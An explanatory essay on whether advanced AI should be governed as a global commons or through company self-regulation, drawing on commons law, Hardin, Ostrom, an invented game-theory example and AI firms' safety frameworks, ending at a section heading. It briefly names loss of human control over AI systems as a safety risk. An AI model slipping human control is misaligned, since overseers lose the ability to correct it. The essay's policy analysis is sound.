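# Should AI be regulated internationally as a global commons or left to company self-regulation?

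## Global commons, public goods and self-regulation

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has no settled international regulator, and people who study or govern it disagree about who should write its rules. Some want international rules made on behalf of everyone, like those that states have made for the high seas and outer space, because AI's effects cross borders and no government can contain them alone. Others would rely mainly on self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, individually or as an industry. They argue that the companies know the technology best and can revise a rule in weeks, while a treaty takes years.

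The dispute is sharper because a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, produce nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe a "stark disparity" between countries that develop frontier AI and those that mainly use systems from elsewhere, and argue that this leaves cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers. Cost explains much of the concentration, because frontier models need enormous amounts of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models. However, some developers share their work more widely by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

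### The legal meaning of a global commons

In law, a global commons is an area or resource outside any state's territory. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Commons* gives the usual list: the high seas, the deep seabed, outer space, Antarctica and the atmosphere. The rules for them differ considerably.

Under Article 89 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state can validly claim sovereignty over any part of the high seas. Every state may sail, fish, lay cables and do research there, and fly overhead, with due regard for the interests of others. This kind of commons mostly leaves everyone free to act. The convention is much stricter about the seabed beyond national limits, which it calls "the Area". Under its *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, the Area and its minerals are the common heritage of mankind. They belong to humanity as a whole, and neither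 states nor companies may appropriate them. An international authority acts on humanity's behalf and must provide for a fair sharing of the proceeds.

Outer space lies somewhere between the two. UNOOSA's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a summary of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty by the UN's space office, lists both a ban on national appropriation and a freedom for all states to explore and use space. Antarctica fits the definition only loosely, since seven states claim parts of it and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 put those claims on hold. The atmosphere is also an awkward fit, because jurists count it as a commons even though, as the *General Course on Public International Law* notes, countries have sovereignty over their own airspace.

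In *Protection of the atmosphere* (2021), the International Law Commission, a United Nations expert body that helps to codify international law, called atmospheric pollution a "common concern of humankind" but explained that the phrase creates no rights or duties by itself. The International Court of Justice went further in an advisory opinion of July 2025. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the court held unanimously that states have binding duties to protect the climate system. It described the atmosphere and the high seas as "global environmental commons" in which all states have an interest, so any state may invoke another's responsibility for a breach. The opinion is advisory, but the treaties and customary rules it interprets are binding on states.

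Common heritage, common concern and global commons are thus different legal ideas, but even official bodies confuse them. IPBES, the intergovernmental science body on biodiversity, lists the high seas, the atmosphere, Antarctica and outer space as global commons and describes all four as the common heritage of humankind. This overstates the law, because the Law of the Sea Convention applies the common heritage principle to the deep seabed, which is not on the IPBES list, but places the high seas above it under a regime of freedoms.

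The term "global commons" is also used more loosely for anything whose condition affects everyone and that no single state can protect alone. *Planetary Commons*, a 2024 paper by the Earth-system scientist Johan Rockström and others, proposed extending the term to all systems that regulate the state of the planet, including those inside national territory, such as the Amazon rainforest and the Greenland ice. Writers on military strategy have also applied it to cyberspace, though critics object that cyberspace's legal status is unsettled and that its history has little in common with that of the seas.

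### The economic meaning

Economists classify goods by two properties, regardless of where the goods are located. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep people who have not paid from using it. Paul Samuelson's 1954 scheme had two classes, private goods and public goods. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and Vincent Ostrom and Elinor Ostrom added the fourth class, common-pool resources, in 1977. The global examples below come from Blomquist and colleagues.

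| | Rivalrous: use leaves less for others | Non-rivalrous: use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | **Private good.** Everyday: a loaf of bread. Global: a cross-border oil reserve | **Club good.** Everyday: a film-streaming subscription. Global: a satellite network |
| **Hard to exclude anyone** | **Common-pool resource.** Everyday: the fish in a village lake. Global: ocean fish stocks | **Public good.** Everyday: street lighting. Global: a stable climate |

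Excludability and rivalry both come in degrees. A fence or a patrol boat can make a resource more excludable, and a road becomes rivalrous when it is congested. One physical thing can also belong in two cells of the table. Elinor Ostrom counted the global atmosphere as a common-pool resource, while the table lists a stable climate as a public good. These classifications are compatible because they cover different aspects of the atmosphere. The air can absorb only so much pollution, and each tonne uses up some of that capacity. The stable climate that results from limiting pollution is available to everyone, and one country's enjoyment of it takes nothing from another's. Anyone classifying a new technology therefore has to specify which part or effect of it they mean.

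The legal and economic meanings do not always apply to the same things. A village lake holds a common-pool resource but is not a global commons, while a ship can cross an empty stretch of the high seas, which are a global commons, without depriving anyone of anything.

Public goods are hard to supply because people can free ride, enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost of the cut but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it has reason to wait for other countries to act. Free riding does not always prevent a good from being supplied. Blomquist and colleagues take from the economist Mancur Olson the idea of a "privileged group", whose members have enough to gain from a good, and enough resources, to provide it whatever others do. A related term is externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had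 no part in the decision that caused it. The standard example is smoke from a factory chimney.

"Commons" and "public good" began as terms for describing incentives. In political argument, people often also use them to suggest that the world should manage something or pay for it together. Even if the description is right, that recommendation needs its own argument.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's fisheries

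*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) makes the best-known argument that users will ruin a shared resource unless something restrains them. Hardin, an American ecologist, was writing mainly about population growth, and his remedy for it was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". His argument begins with a pasture open to all, where each herder considers adding one more animal. The herder would keep all the proceeds from selling the extra animal, a gain Hardin puts at nearly +1, but would bear only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, because all the herders share it.

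Suppose that *n* herders share the pasture, and that an extra animal earns its owner 1 but does damage worth *c*, which all the herders share equally. The owner gains 1 − *c*/*n*, while the group as a whole gains 1 − *c*. When *c* is between 1 and *n*, the owner profits but the group loses. With 100 herders and damage of 3, for example, the owner gains 0.97 and the group loses 2. Every herder has the same incentive to add animals, so the herds grow past what the pasture can support.

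Hardin saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, because polluters put something harmful into the commons, whereas herders take something out. A factory owner's share of the harm from untreated waste is smaller than the cost of treating it. Private property can prevent overgrazing, since each owner bears the damage to their own plot. But the air is hard to fence, so Hardin thought pollution called for coercive laws, or for taxes that make treating waste cheaper than dumping it.

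Hardin had little faith in voluntary restraint. He argued that people who respond to a plea for smaller families leave fewer descendants than people who ignore it, so the willingness to hold back dies out. The biology is shaky, but a similar worry applies to firms, since a company that holds back at its own expense may lose business to one that does not. Hardin was also uneasy about regulators, because he thought officials with discretion were unusually open to corruption, and he called it a great challenge to find ways of keeping them honest.

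Elinor Ostrom spent decades comparing this kind of prediction with real cases. Hardin's pasture had no owner and no rules, and many readers assumed that all common-pool resources were like that. Ostrom pointed out that a government, a private owner or a community can own such a resource, so the type of good does not determine who controls it. Her group screened more than 500 case studies and coded the few with enough detail, which covered 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the fishing groups, 33 had made their own informal rules about who could fish where and how, and no government managed any of them. Of the 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well, a larger share than among those run by government agencies.

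Ostrom and the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker designed experiments that helped show where Hardin's logic does hold. Eight people each divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared pool whose return depended on what all eight put in. The group earned far more if it put 36 tokens into the pool than if it put in the 64 that game theory predicted for self-interested players. Players who could not talk and saw only the group's total put in even more than predicted. Letting players talk reduced the overuse and raised joint earnings, although no one could enforce any agreements they made.

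Ostrom had hoped to find particular rules that went with success. She gave that up, because groups that succeeded used very different rules, and looked for broader regularities, which she called design principles:

- Clear boundaries mark off both the resource and the people entitled to use it.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more pay more.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
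- Monitors who are users, or who answer to the users, watch both people's behaviour and the condition of the resource.
- Sanctions are graduated: a first offence draws a light penalty and repeated offences draw heavier ones.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- Where the resource is part of a larger system, local bodies sit within larger ones.

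Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later examined more than 100 studies that tested the principles. In two-thirds of the studies, resource systems that lasted had most of these features and systems that failed did not.

It is uncertain how far this applies to a global problem. The fisheries and canals were small or medium in scale, and Ostrom herself found that the pessimistic models predict behaviour fairly accurately where people do not know one another and cannot communicate well. Her work also does not support company self-regulation in general. Fishers who help to set a catch limit suffer if it is too high, whereas a company writing its own safety rules may, like Hardin's factory owner, be deciding about harm that falls mostly on outsiders, who have no vote on the rules and no way to check whether the company follows them.

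### Who can make the rules

Rules can come from any level between a single company and an international agency. A company acting alone can make a voluntary commitment, a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. AI developers' safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. They are published policies on which model capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. An industry can also act collectively, as American film studios do when they rate films through their own association. Members can pressure each other, but an industry body has only the authority its members are willing to give it.

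A government may license private bodies to set standards or check compliance, an arrangement known as private governance. In the European Union, state-approved private firms assess many medical devices before manufacturers may sell them. National law can go further and give a public regulator power to demand documents, impose fines and ban products, though that power is weak outside the country's borders. States can also commit by treaty to follow common rules. An international agency adds permanent staff, who may inspect sites or issue licences if the member states have agreed to let them.

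International rules for a commons need national law to reach private firms, because treaties mostly bind states, which then have to bind companies. Under the Outer Space Treaty, as UNOOSA summarises it, a state is responsible for its national space activities even when a private body carries them out. States that have joined the Law of the Sea Convention must ensure that their companies follow the seabed rules. The International Law Commission expected states to protect the atmosphere through their own legislation, administration and courts. According to ASIL, the International Court of Justice would hold a state responsible for breaches that include failing to regulate private actors.

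Ostrom's early work on water in California describes a small-scale mixture of private and public governance that neither "the market" nor "the state" describes well. Users had pumped so much from a coastal groundwater basin that seawater was seeping in. Private water companies, city utilities, oil companies and residents met every month in a private association, fought each other in court, and went to the legislature and the voters to create a special public district to replenish the basin.

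A choice between "global commons" and "self-regulation" leaves out most of this range. It also compares different kinds of things, because a commons is a kind of area or good and self-regulation is a way of making rules. The high seas, for example, are legally a global commons, but the rules for fishing there start from the freedom of states to fish. A case against one option also doesn't establish the other. If AI companies break their promises, that is a reason to stop relying on promises, but it supports national licensing at least as directly as it supports a world agency. If a treaty would be unworkable, governments can still legislate at home or put licensed inspectors into the companies. The best arrangement for a particular danger depends on who can cause the harm, whether outsiders can verify that a party is keeping its promises, what that party loses by cheating, and how much of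 the necessary knowledge and equipment private firms hold.

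## The proposal to govern AI as a global commons

Creutzig, Denton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* that the world should govern AI as a global commons, with coordinated rules on its social, environmental and safety risks. The paper appeared in March 2026 in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, a journal about human health and the natural systems it depends on. At least three of the nine authors work in environmental research, and the group treats AI's risks as interacting parts of one system, much as climate researchers treat risks to the Earth.

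### Three kinds of risk and three things to regulate

Creutzig and colleagues sort the risks into social, planetary and safety domains. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division and lists risks in each domain. Creutzig and O'Neill worked on both papers. The social risks include mass unemployment, rising inequality, automated persuasion and the concentration of power in a few companies. The planetary risks come from the electricity, water and materials that AI consumes and the electronic waste it creates. The safety risks it lists are loss of human control over AI systems and, at worst, human extinction. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which about two-thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, although 38% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as extinction.

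The case for tackling the domains together rests on feedbacks between them. O'Neill and colleagues describe one that runs from the social domain to safety, in which AI-generated misinformation weakens public institutions and makes them worse at overseeing AI. They also warn of a rebound effect. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners tend to produce more rather than use fewer resources, so AI that cuts the resources behind each product could still raise total resource use. Creutzig and colleagues see two further drivers behind the risks, the pursuit of monopoly power in AI and a media environment full of AI. If they are right, a regulator who handles each risk separately will miss these causes.

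However, a single government could act on most of the feedbacks described above by making its media, energy and AI safety regulators work together. The feedbacks therefore support coordinated regulation, whether national or international. The case for international rules also depends on the premise that AI built in one country harms people in others, and that their own governments cannot prevent it.

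Creutzig and colleagues propose regulating data, energy and compute, which are inputs to AI. A rule on one input can address several risks at once. O'Neill and colleagues suggest capping data centres' energy use or setting "compute budgets" that limit processing power. Either measure would curb emissions and might also slow the race to build more capable models. They also favour Pigouvian taxes, which add the cost of environmental damage to the price of an activity, so that heavy computing goes ahead only where its benefits outweigh the damage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats control of compute as one tool alongside performance standards for models and rules on training data, technical methods and staff.

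Compute is an imperfect measure of a model's danger, though. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper for the United Nations University, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) pointed out that more efficient algorithms could weaken the link between the computing power used to build a model and what it can do. A compute cap set for today's methods would then allow more dangerous models each year, even if every developer obeyed it.

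Creutzig and colleagues make fairly modest recommendations in their *Lancet Planetary Health* article. They would limit agentic AI (systems that act without step-by-step human direction), give social media companies incentives to use algorithms that reduce polarisation, and pay attention to fairness between countries. O'Neill and colleagues go much further. They start from post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries, and suggest turning the core AI laboratories into not-for-profit bodies under collective ownership. They also see a strong argument for nationalising AI development or moving it into an international institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. People can agree that AI needs international rules without sharing O'Neill and colleagues' economic views or supporting their proposals.

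O'Neill and colleagues propose governing AI through Elinor Ostrom's idea of polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority at different levels share the work. They think it suits AI because AI is global and fast-moving, involves many parties, and produces externalities and collective action problems. These features are a reasonable argument for polycentric governance, but they don't show that AI is a commons, since international banking has them too and hardly anyone calls it a commons.

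### Is it a tragedy of the commons?

Three years earlier, Hausenloy and Dennis had used Hardin's phrase to warn that AI risks a "tragedy of the commons" if no one governs it. The commons they saw under threat was humanity's collective capacity to adapt to rapid technological change. This could mean that schools, courts and labour markets can absorb only so much upheaval at once, and that every company that releases a disruptive model uses up some of that capacity without compensating anyone for it.

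Their remedy is much milder than Hardin's "mutual coercion". They advised the UN to build norms and consensus first and leave technical regulation for later, because it had little ability to oversee advanced models and a few private companies, mostly American, held most of the safety expertise and compute. They also wanted the UN to submit companies' safety plans to international scrutiny, consult countries on how much global risk from AI they would accept, and help poorer countries take part. They argued that binding rules would be hard to write because developers can't fully explain how their models work, some abilities are discovered only after release, and a test that finds no danger doesn't prove that a model is safe.

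Hausenloy and Dennis presented norm-building as a way to gain time. Norm-building fits poorly with their diagnosis, because in Hardin's model every herder does better by breaking the norm. Ostrom's experiments, in which communication by itself reduced overuse, give it some support. But they involved small groups in a laboratory, and the rewards for breaking a norm in AI are vastly larger.

Writing in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, Agafonow and Pérez call artificial general intelligence (AGI) an "additive" tragedy of the global commons, not a "subtractive" one. AGI is AI that could do almost any intellectual task a human can. In Hardin's terms, its developers are more like the factory owner who pollutes a commons than the herders who overgraze it. Agafonow and Pérez therefore want to control AGI at the source, by restricting critical microchips to authorised AGI laboratories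 as tightly as governments restrict uranium, and by requiring developers to isolate AGI systems in secure computing environments. They fault the European Union's AI Act for regulating applications of AI but not the AGI technology itself.

In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a Just Security essay written while the AI Act was still a draft, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman uses "tragedy" to describe the politics of governing AI. He argues that three obstacles kept years of principles and declarations from doing much to slow the release of more powerful systems.

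- **Private power.** AI research has moved from universities into companies. In 2014 academic institutions released most machine learning models, but by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant ones that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Around 70% of people with new AI doctorates were going into industry, against about 20% two decades before.
- **Hesitant states.** Most governments worry more about regulating too much than too little, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. Chesterman connects this to a dilemma that David Collingridge described about half a century ago. A new technology is easy to control early on, when no one knows enough about its harms to justify slowing it down. Once the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive.
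- **Weak international bodies.** The world's processes for solving collective problems work badly, as the climate crisis shows. International organisations are also poorly suited to direct participation by private firms, and often oppose it, which is awkward when private firms dominate the field.

Chesterman concludes that the parties with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. This differs from Hardin's problem, in which the herders are all alike. Each is both culprit and victim, so each can offer restraint in exchange for everyone else's. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so they could suffer from an AI disaster but could hardly cause one, and they have little restraint to trade.

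### Classifying the parts of AI

"AI" covers several things with different owners and different economics. The table below sorts six of them by excludability and rivalry.

| Part or effect of AI | Can anyone keep others out? | Does one use leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model weights | Yes, the developer keeps the file secret and sells access | No | Club good |
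| Open model weights | Hardly, once people have downloaded copies | No | Public good |
| Chips and electricity | Yes | Yes | Private goods |
| Public web data used for training | Only partly, with logins and blocks | No, as far as the text itself goes | Public good, or a club good where sites close |
| The atmosphere | Hardly | Yes, its capacity to absorb emissions | Common-pool resource |
| Freedom from AI catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

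Only the atmosphere is a common-pool resource, and only the atmosphere counts as a global commons in law. The other rows need some qualification.

A model's weights, its trained parameters, are stored in a file, and copying the file leaves the original intact, so weights are never rivalrous. Running the model can be, because every answer takes time on a chip and heavy use can slow the service for everyone. Whether weights are a club good or a public good depends on who has the file. Hausenloy and Dennis observe that people can distribute a released model cheaply across borders and copy it to any computer. The developer may attach a licence that forbids some uses, but can do little to enforce it against strangers abroad and cannot recall the copies.

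In economics, a public good can be harmful. A model that could help someone build a weapon would technically be a public good once its weights were open, because it would be equally available to everyone. Releasing it would also reduce the public good in the last row of the table, freedom from catastrophe. Protecting one of these public goods may require restricting the other.

Chips and electricity are ordinary private goods, which makes them the least like a commons and the easiest part of AI to govern. A seller can refuse a buyer, and Chesterman notes that computing hardware is physical and can be inspected. When Chesterman wrote, the most prominent use of this kind of control was the United States' restrictions on exporting high-performance chips to China. Those restrictions show that a state can deny others access to chips, but the United States was using them to stay ahead of a rival,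 not to govern AI on everyone's behalf.

Web data is a mixed case. The text is a public good, because when a company copies an article to train a model, the article stays online for everyone else. But the copying uses some of the website's server capacity, and if readers then get their answers from a chatbot, the site may lose income and restrict access or stop publishing. Heavy use can therefore reduce people's willingness to publish openly, much as heavy fishing depletes a fish stock.

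AI's carbon emissions affect the atmosphere, but a tonne of carbon dioxide from a data centre does the same damage as a tonne from a steelworks, so climate agreements can cover these emissions without a treaty on AI. For now, outsiders lack good figures on them. Euronews (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative during London Climate Action Week in June, under which companies would measure and disclose their carbon pollution and their use of water and land. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, describes legal gaps that strengthen the reliance on industry self-regulation and reports criticism that regulators put human safety ahead of environmental harm. It cites Microsoft's renaming of a web page from "AI in Oil & Gas" to "AI in Energy" after a backlash as an example of companies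 managing their reputations.

### Safety as the public good

The remaining row, freedom from catastrophe, is close to what Blomquist and colleagues have in mind. Their March 2025 paper, by sixteen authors from institutions including Oxford, Cambridge, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment, examines AI safety, not AI, as a global public good. They mention that others have called AI technology itself a global public good because it could help with disease, poverty and climate change. But governments can keep the technology from other countries. Blomquist and colleagues point to American executive orders of January 2025 that moved towards restricting its transfer abroad and could help divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots".

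Protection from an AI disaster is hard to withhold. If developers prevent a worldwide catastrophe, every country benefits, whether or not it contributed. Blomquist and colleagues cite a low risk of world war and the eradication of a disease as established examples of such goods. Markets tend to supply too little safety, because a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but can't charge the rest of the world for the protection.

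The paper also counts safety knowledge and practices as part of the good, though they fit the concept less closely. A laboratory can keep a safety technique secret, so the technique is a club good until someone publishes it. Governments would have to act to make such knowledge universally accessible.

Blomquist and colleagues describe three difficulties with treating AI safety as a global commons. The first is accountability. Safety needs broad cooperation, but sharing responsibility for it must not make the leading developers and their governments less responsible, since they have far more power over the outcome than anyone else.

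A second difficulty is that some safety work also makes models more capable, and some requires very capable models. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer for the public and more useful to an army. Sharing safety advances can therefore conflict with limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. Climate cooperation has no close equivalent, because teaching another country to build wind turbines doesn't help it burn coal.

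The third difficulty is fairness. Safety requirements could hold back poorer countries that want to use AI to reduce poverty, or could entrench existing inequities. These countries did little to create the danger, and even rules that the leading states wrote for their own firms might raise the price of AI for everyone.

A "privileged group", in Mancur Olson's sense, might supply the good anyway. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power could enforce safety standards mainly for its own benefit and still protect other countries, although uncoordinated moves might also speed up a race between rivals. This would work only if that power could control the main sources of danger. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) warns of a "barrel effect", in which a regulatory gap in any one country could become a global risk, just as a barrel's shortest stave limits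 how much water it can hold. Climate stability depends on total emissions, so a large cut in one place can offset a small increase in another, but care by other AI developers would not offset one developer's carelessness if that alone were enough to cause a catastrophe.

### An invented example

One argument for regulation is that AI companies don't bear the full cost of the harm they might do. Another is that states compete. These arguments are easy to confuse, but an invented example can show the difference. Its figures are not estimates of real risks.

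Suppose an AI company could spend $2bn on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a worldwide disaster by 2 percentage points. The disaster would do $1,000bn of harm, so the safeguard prevents $20bn of harm on average, ten times what it costs. But the company is worth $50bn and can lose no more than that, so the rest of the harm would fall on other people. The company declines the safeguard because its own expected gain is only 2% of $50bn, or $1bn, which is less than the safeguard costs.

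The country where the company is based would bear a quarter of the harm, or $250bn, so the safeguard is worth 2% of that, or $5bn, to its people. Even if the government counts the company's $2bn as a cost to the nation, the country comes out $3bn ahead. The government therefore requires the safeguard, whether or not other countries have rules on AI.

So far the example involves an externality but doesn't require a treaty. A national law is enough because the country's own share of the harm exceeds the whole cost of the safeguard. The law can also bind all the country's AI companies equally, so none loses business to a less careful competitor at home.

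Rivalry between states changes the result. Suppose a second country is in the same position, with its own AI company, its own $2bn safeguard and its own quarter of the harm. Each safeguard takes 2 percentage points off the risk, which is worth $5bn to each country. Suppose also that a country that requires the safeguard alone falls behind, which costs it $6bn and gives its rival a lead worth $6bn. If both require it, neither falls behind, and each gains $8bn (5 + 5 − 2). If only one does, it loses $3bn (5 − 2 − 6), while its rival gains $11bn (5 + 6). The table gives all the results in billions of dollars, compared with neither acting.

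| | Country B requires the safeguard | Country B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A requires the safeguard** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets −3, B gets 11 |
| **Country A does not** | A gets 11, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off without the requirement, since it gets 11 instead of 8 if B adopts it and 0 instead of −3 if B does not. The same is true for B. Both therefore go without it and get 0, although both would prefer the 8 they would each get if both adopted it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it has the same structure as Hardin's pasture, with states in place of herders. Chesterman describes the same problem, in which governments hold back because tough rules might benefit another country.

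In this example, the externality alone is a reason for national regulation, and rivalry between states is the reason for making the rules international. An agreement would have to remove the gain from cheating. A side that breaks it while the other complies gets $11bn instead of $8bn, so the expected penalty has to exceed $3bn. If the other side would detect only half of all breaches, the penalty itself has to exceed $6bn.

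The result depends on how much a country loses by falling behind. If that loss were less than $3bn, each government would require the safeguard whatever the other did, and neither would need a treaty. People who disagree about international AI rules may therefore be disagreeing about how much a country loses, in money or security, when it alone makes its companies take more care. No one can measure this loss precisely, and governments that believe they are in a race will tend to assume that it is large.

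National regulation can also fail without rivalry. If the safeguard cost $8bn, a country acting alone would get only $5bn of benefit, so it would decline even if it had no rivals. If two countries acted together, each would gain $10bn for its $8bn. This is ordinary free riding, and it is a second reason for international rules when safety is expensive. Countries outside the pair bear the other half of the harm, so they would gain $20bn if both governments acted, but neither government has to count that benefit.

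### Objections to the label, and a reply

Nearly everything AI depends on has an owner and is located inside a country. The high seas needed special rules because no state had authority over them, but a government can already inspect, tax or shut down a data centre on its territory. If "global commons" includes the common heritage principle and its ban on appropriation, governments would have to take models away from the companies that built them. O'Neill and colleagues would welcome something like that, but many people who want international safety rules would not, and the label could lose their support for rules they might otherwise accept.

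"Commons" can also suggest that everyone should have access. Open Future, a European think tank on digital openness, used the word in roughly this sense in *AI is already out there. We need commons-based governance, not a moratorium* (2023), its response to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. It argued that democratic governance, not containment, would deal with AI's harms, and that people who care about safety should make models and their training data available for scrutiny. Internet Policy Review's *AI as commons* focuses on ownership. It argues that communities should own AI tools and infrastructure and control how their data trains models, and it cautions against "open-source" models that corporations co-opt.

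Agafonow and Pérez also write of a global commons, but they want chips guarded like uranium. People who want to open AI up and people who want to lock parts of it away both use the term. Both uses are legitimate, since a commons can have boundaries, as Ostrom's successful fisheries did, or be open to every state, as the high seas are. A treaty that called AI a commons without defining the term would give countries grounds to claim access to the most advanced models. This matters more for model weights than for most things, because a state can close a fishery after a bad year, but no one can withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied.

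Blomquist and colleagues raise a third worry, about accountability. If AI safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that could cause a catastrophe may shift the blame to everyone else. But a shared interest doesn't have to mean equal duties. In the invented example, two governments make the rules and two companies install the safeguards, while the whole world benefits. A treaty can give duties to the parties that could cause the harm, and give the rest a right to information and a say. It has to spell this out, because the word "commons" does not imply it.

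*The planetary commons* (Rockström, Kotzé and colleagues, 2024) offers a reply to the objection about private property by proposing to extend the term "global commons" beyond areas outside national territory. It argues that the older idea of a global commons dates from a time when states assumed that the Earth would stay stable and were thinking mainly about access to resources, geopolitics and fairly minor environmental damage. Many of the systems that keep the planet habitable, such as permafrost, tropical rainforests, coral reefs and wetlands, lie wholly or partly inside countries. Rockström and colleagues would protect these systems because of that function, wherever they are.

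They support this with a chain of effects that crosses borders. Meltwater from Greenland's ice sheet weakens the sinking of dense water in the North Atlantic, which slows a major ocean current. Heat then builds up in the Southern Ocean and speeds the melting of West Antarctica, and the tropical rain belt may shift, possibly affecting the Amazon. Since changes in one country can alter rainfall on another continent, they see little reason for international duties to stop at the border. They accept that states would have to adjust their ideas of sovereignty, and they propose support and compensation for those that take on new obligations. They don't claim to have worked out the institutions in detail.

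By the same reasoning, a data centre's location on private land in one country would not settle whether other countries may ask for rules about it. This part of the reply seems right, whether or not AI is called a "commons". States already accept treaty duties about things inside their borders, and under the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, their duties extend to regulating private companies.

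The comparison is weaker in other ways. Rockström and colleagues write about biophysical systems that existed before anyone regulated them and that people damage by interfering. Frontier AI exists only because companies build it, and the world would not lose a life-support system if they stopped. Earth scientists can also estimate, with wide margins, how much warming an ice sheet can withstand, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI, and Hausenloy and Dennis doubted that testing could establish that a model is safe. Compensation would also work differently. Paying a country to leave its rainforest standing often means compensating a poorer country for lost income, whereas the states that would have to restrain frontier AI lead the field and fear losing that position.

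Rockström and colleagues want to protect what a forest does for the climate, which is compatible with Brazil owning the forest. If their argument applies to AI, the commons would be people's freedom from catastrophe. The models, chips and data centres would remain property, most of it private, and states would have to regulate it to keep everyone safe.

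## AI companies' own safety commitments since 2023

Private companies own most of the models, chips and data centres, and since 2023 they have also written most of the rules for handling dangerous models. Governments encouraged this, partly because few had laws ready.

### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The reporters O'Brien and Miller described the commitments at the time as an immediate step before a longer push to get Congress to pass laws. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

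Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, sort the eight commitments into three groups. On product safety, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders try to make their models misbehave (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about dangers. On security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The other four commitments, on public trust, include marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, and reporting what models can and can't do.

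The July version covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than the best one without the commitments applying to it. The September version closed this gap by using the company's own most advanced model as the threshold.

The next round of commitments came at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Zhipu of China, Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds.

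The White House commitments contained no such promise to stop. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the signatories set no penalty for missing the deadline. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and still urged Mistral to publish a full one.

Three leading companies already had such a document before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit.

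### How a safety framework works

The frameworks use different terms but have much the same structure. OpenAI goes through five steps under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

1. It chooses which harms to track, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It is concerned with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
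2. It sets two capability thresholds for each kind of harm. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could open up new ones.
3. Staff test each new model. Automated tests come first because they are cheap, and experts then look more closely at models that may be near a threshold.
4. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, such as filters on dangerous requests and better protection for the weights. A Critical model needs them during development too, because it could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.
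5. A group of OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and recommends whether to go ahead. The company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

If a new model does well on automated biology tests, experts try to find out whether it would give a novice real help in making a biological weapon or only repeat what is in textbooks. If they think the help is real, the model counts as High, and the company can't release it until the filters block enough of the dangerous requests. Someone has to judge how much help is too much and how many dangerous requests may get past the filters, and a company that wants to release the model has a reason to be lenient.

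The Institute's reviewers found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. They also looked at who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. They found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to the deployment decision.

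The people who decide whether a model is safe enough are also responsible for the company's revenue. Safety staff answer to the company's managers. By contrast, in the groups Elinor Ostrom studied that managed shared resources successfully, monitors either used the resource themselves or answered to those who did.

### Measuring whether companies keep their word

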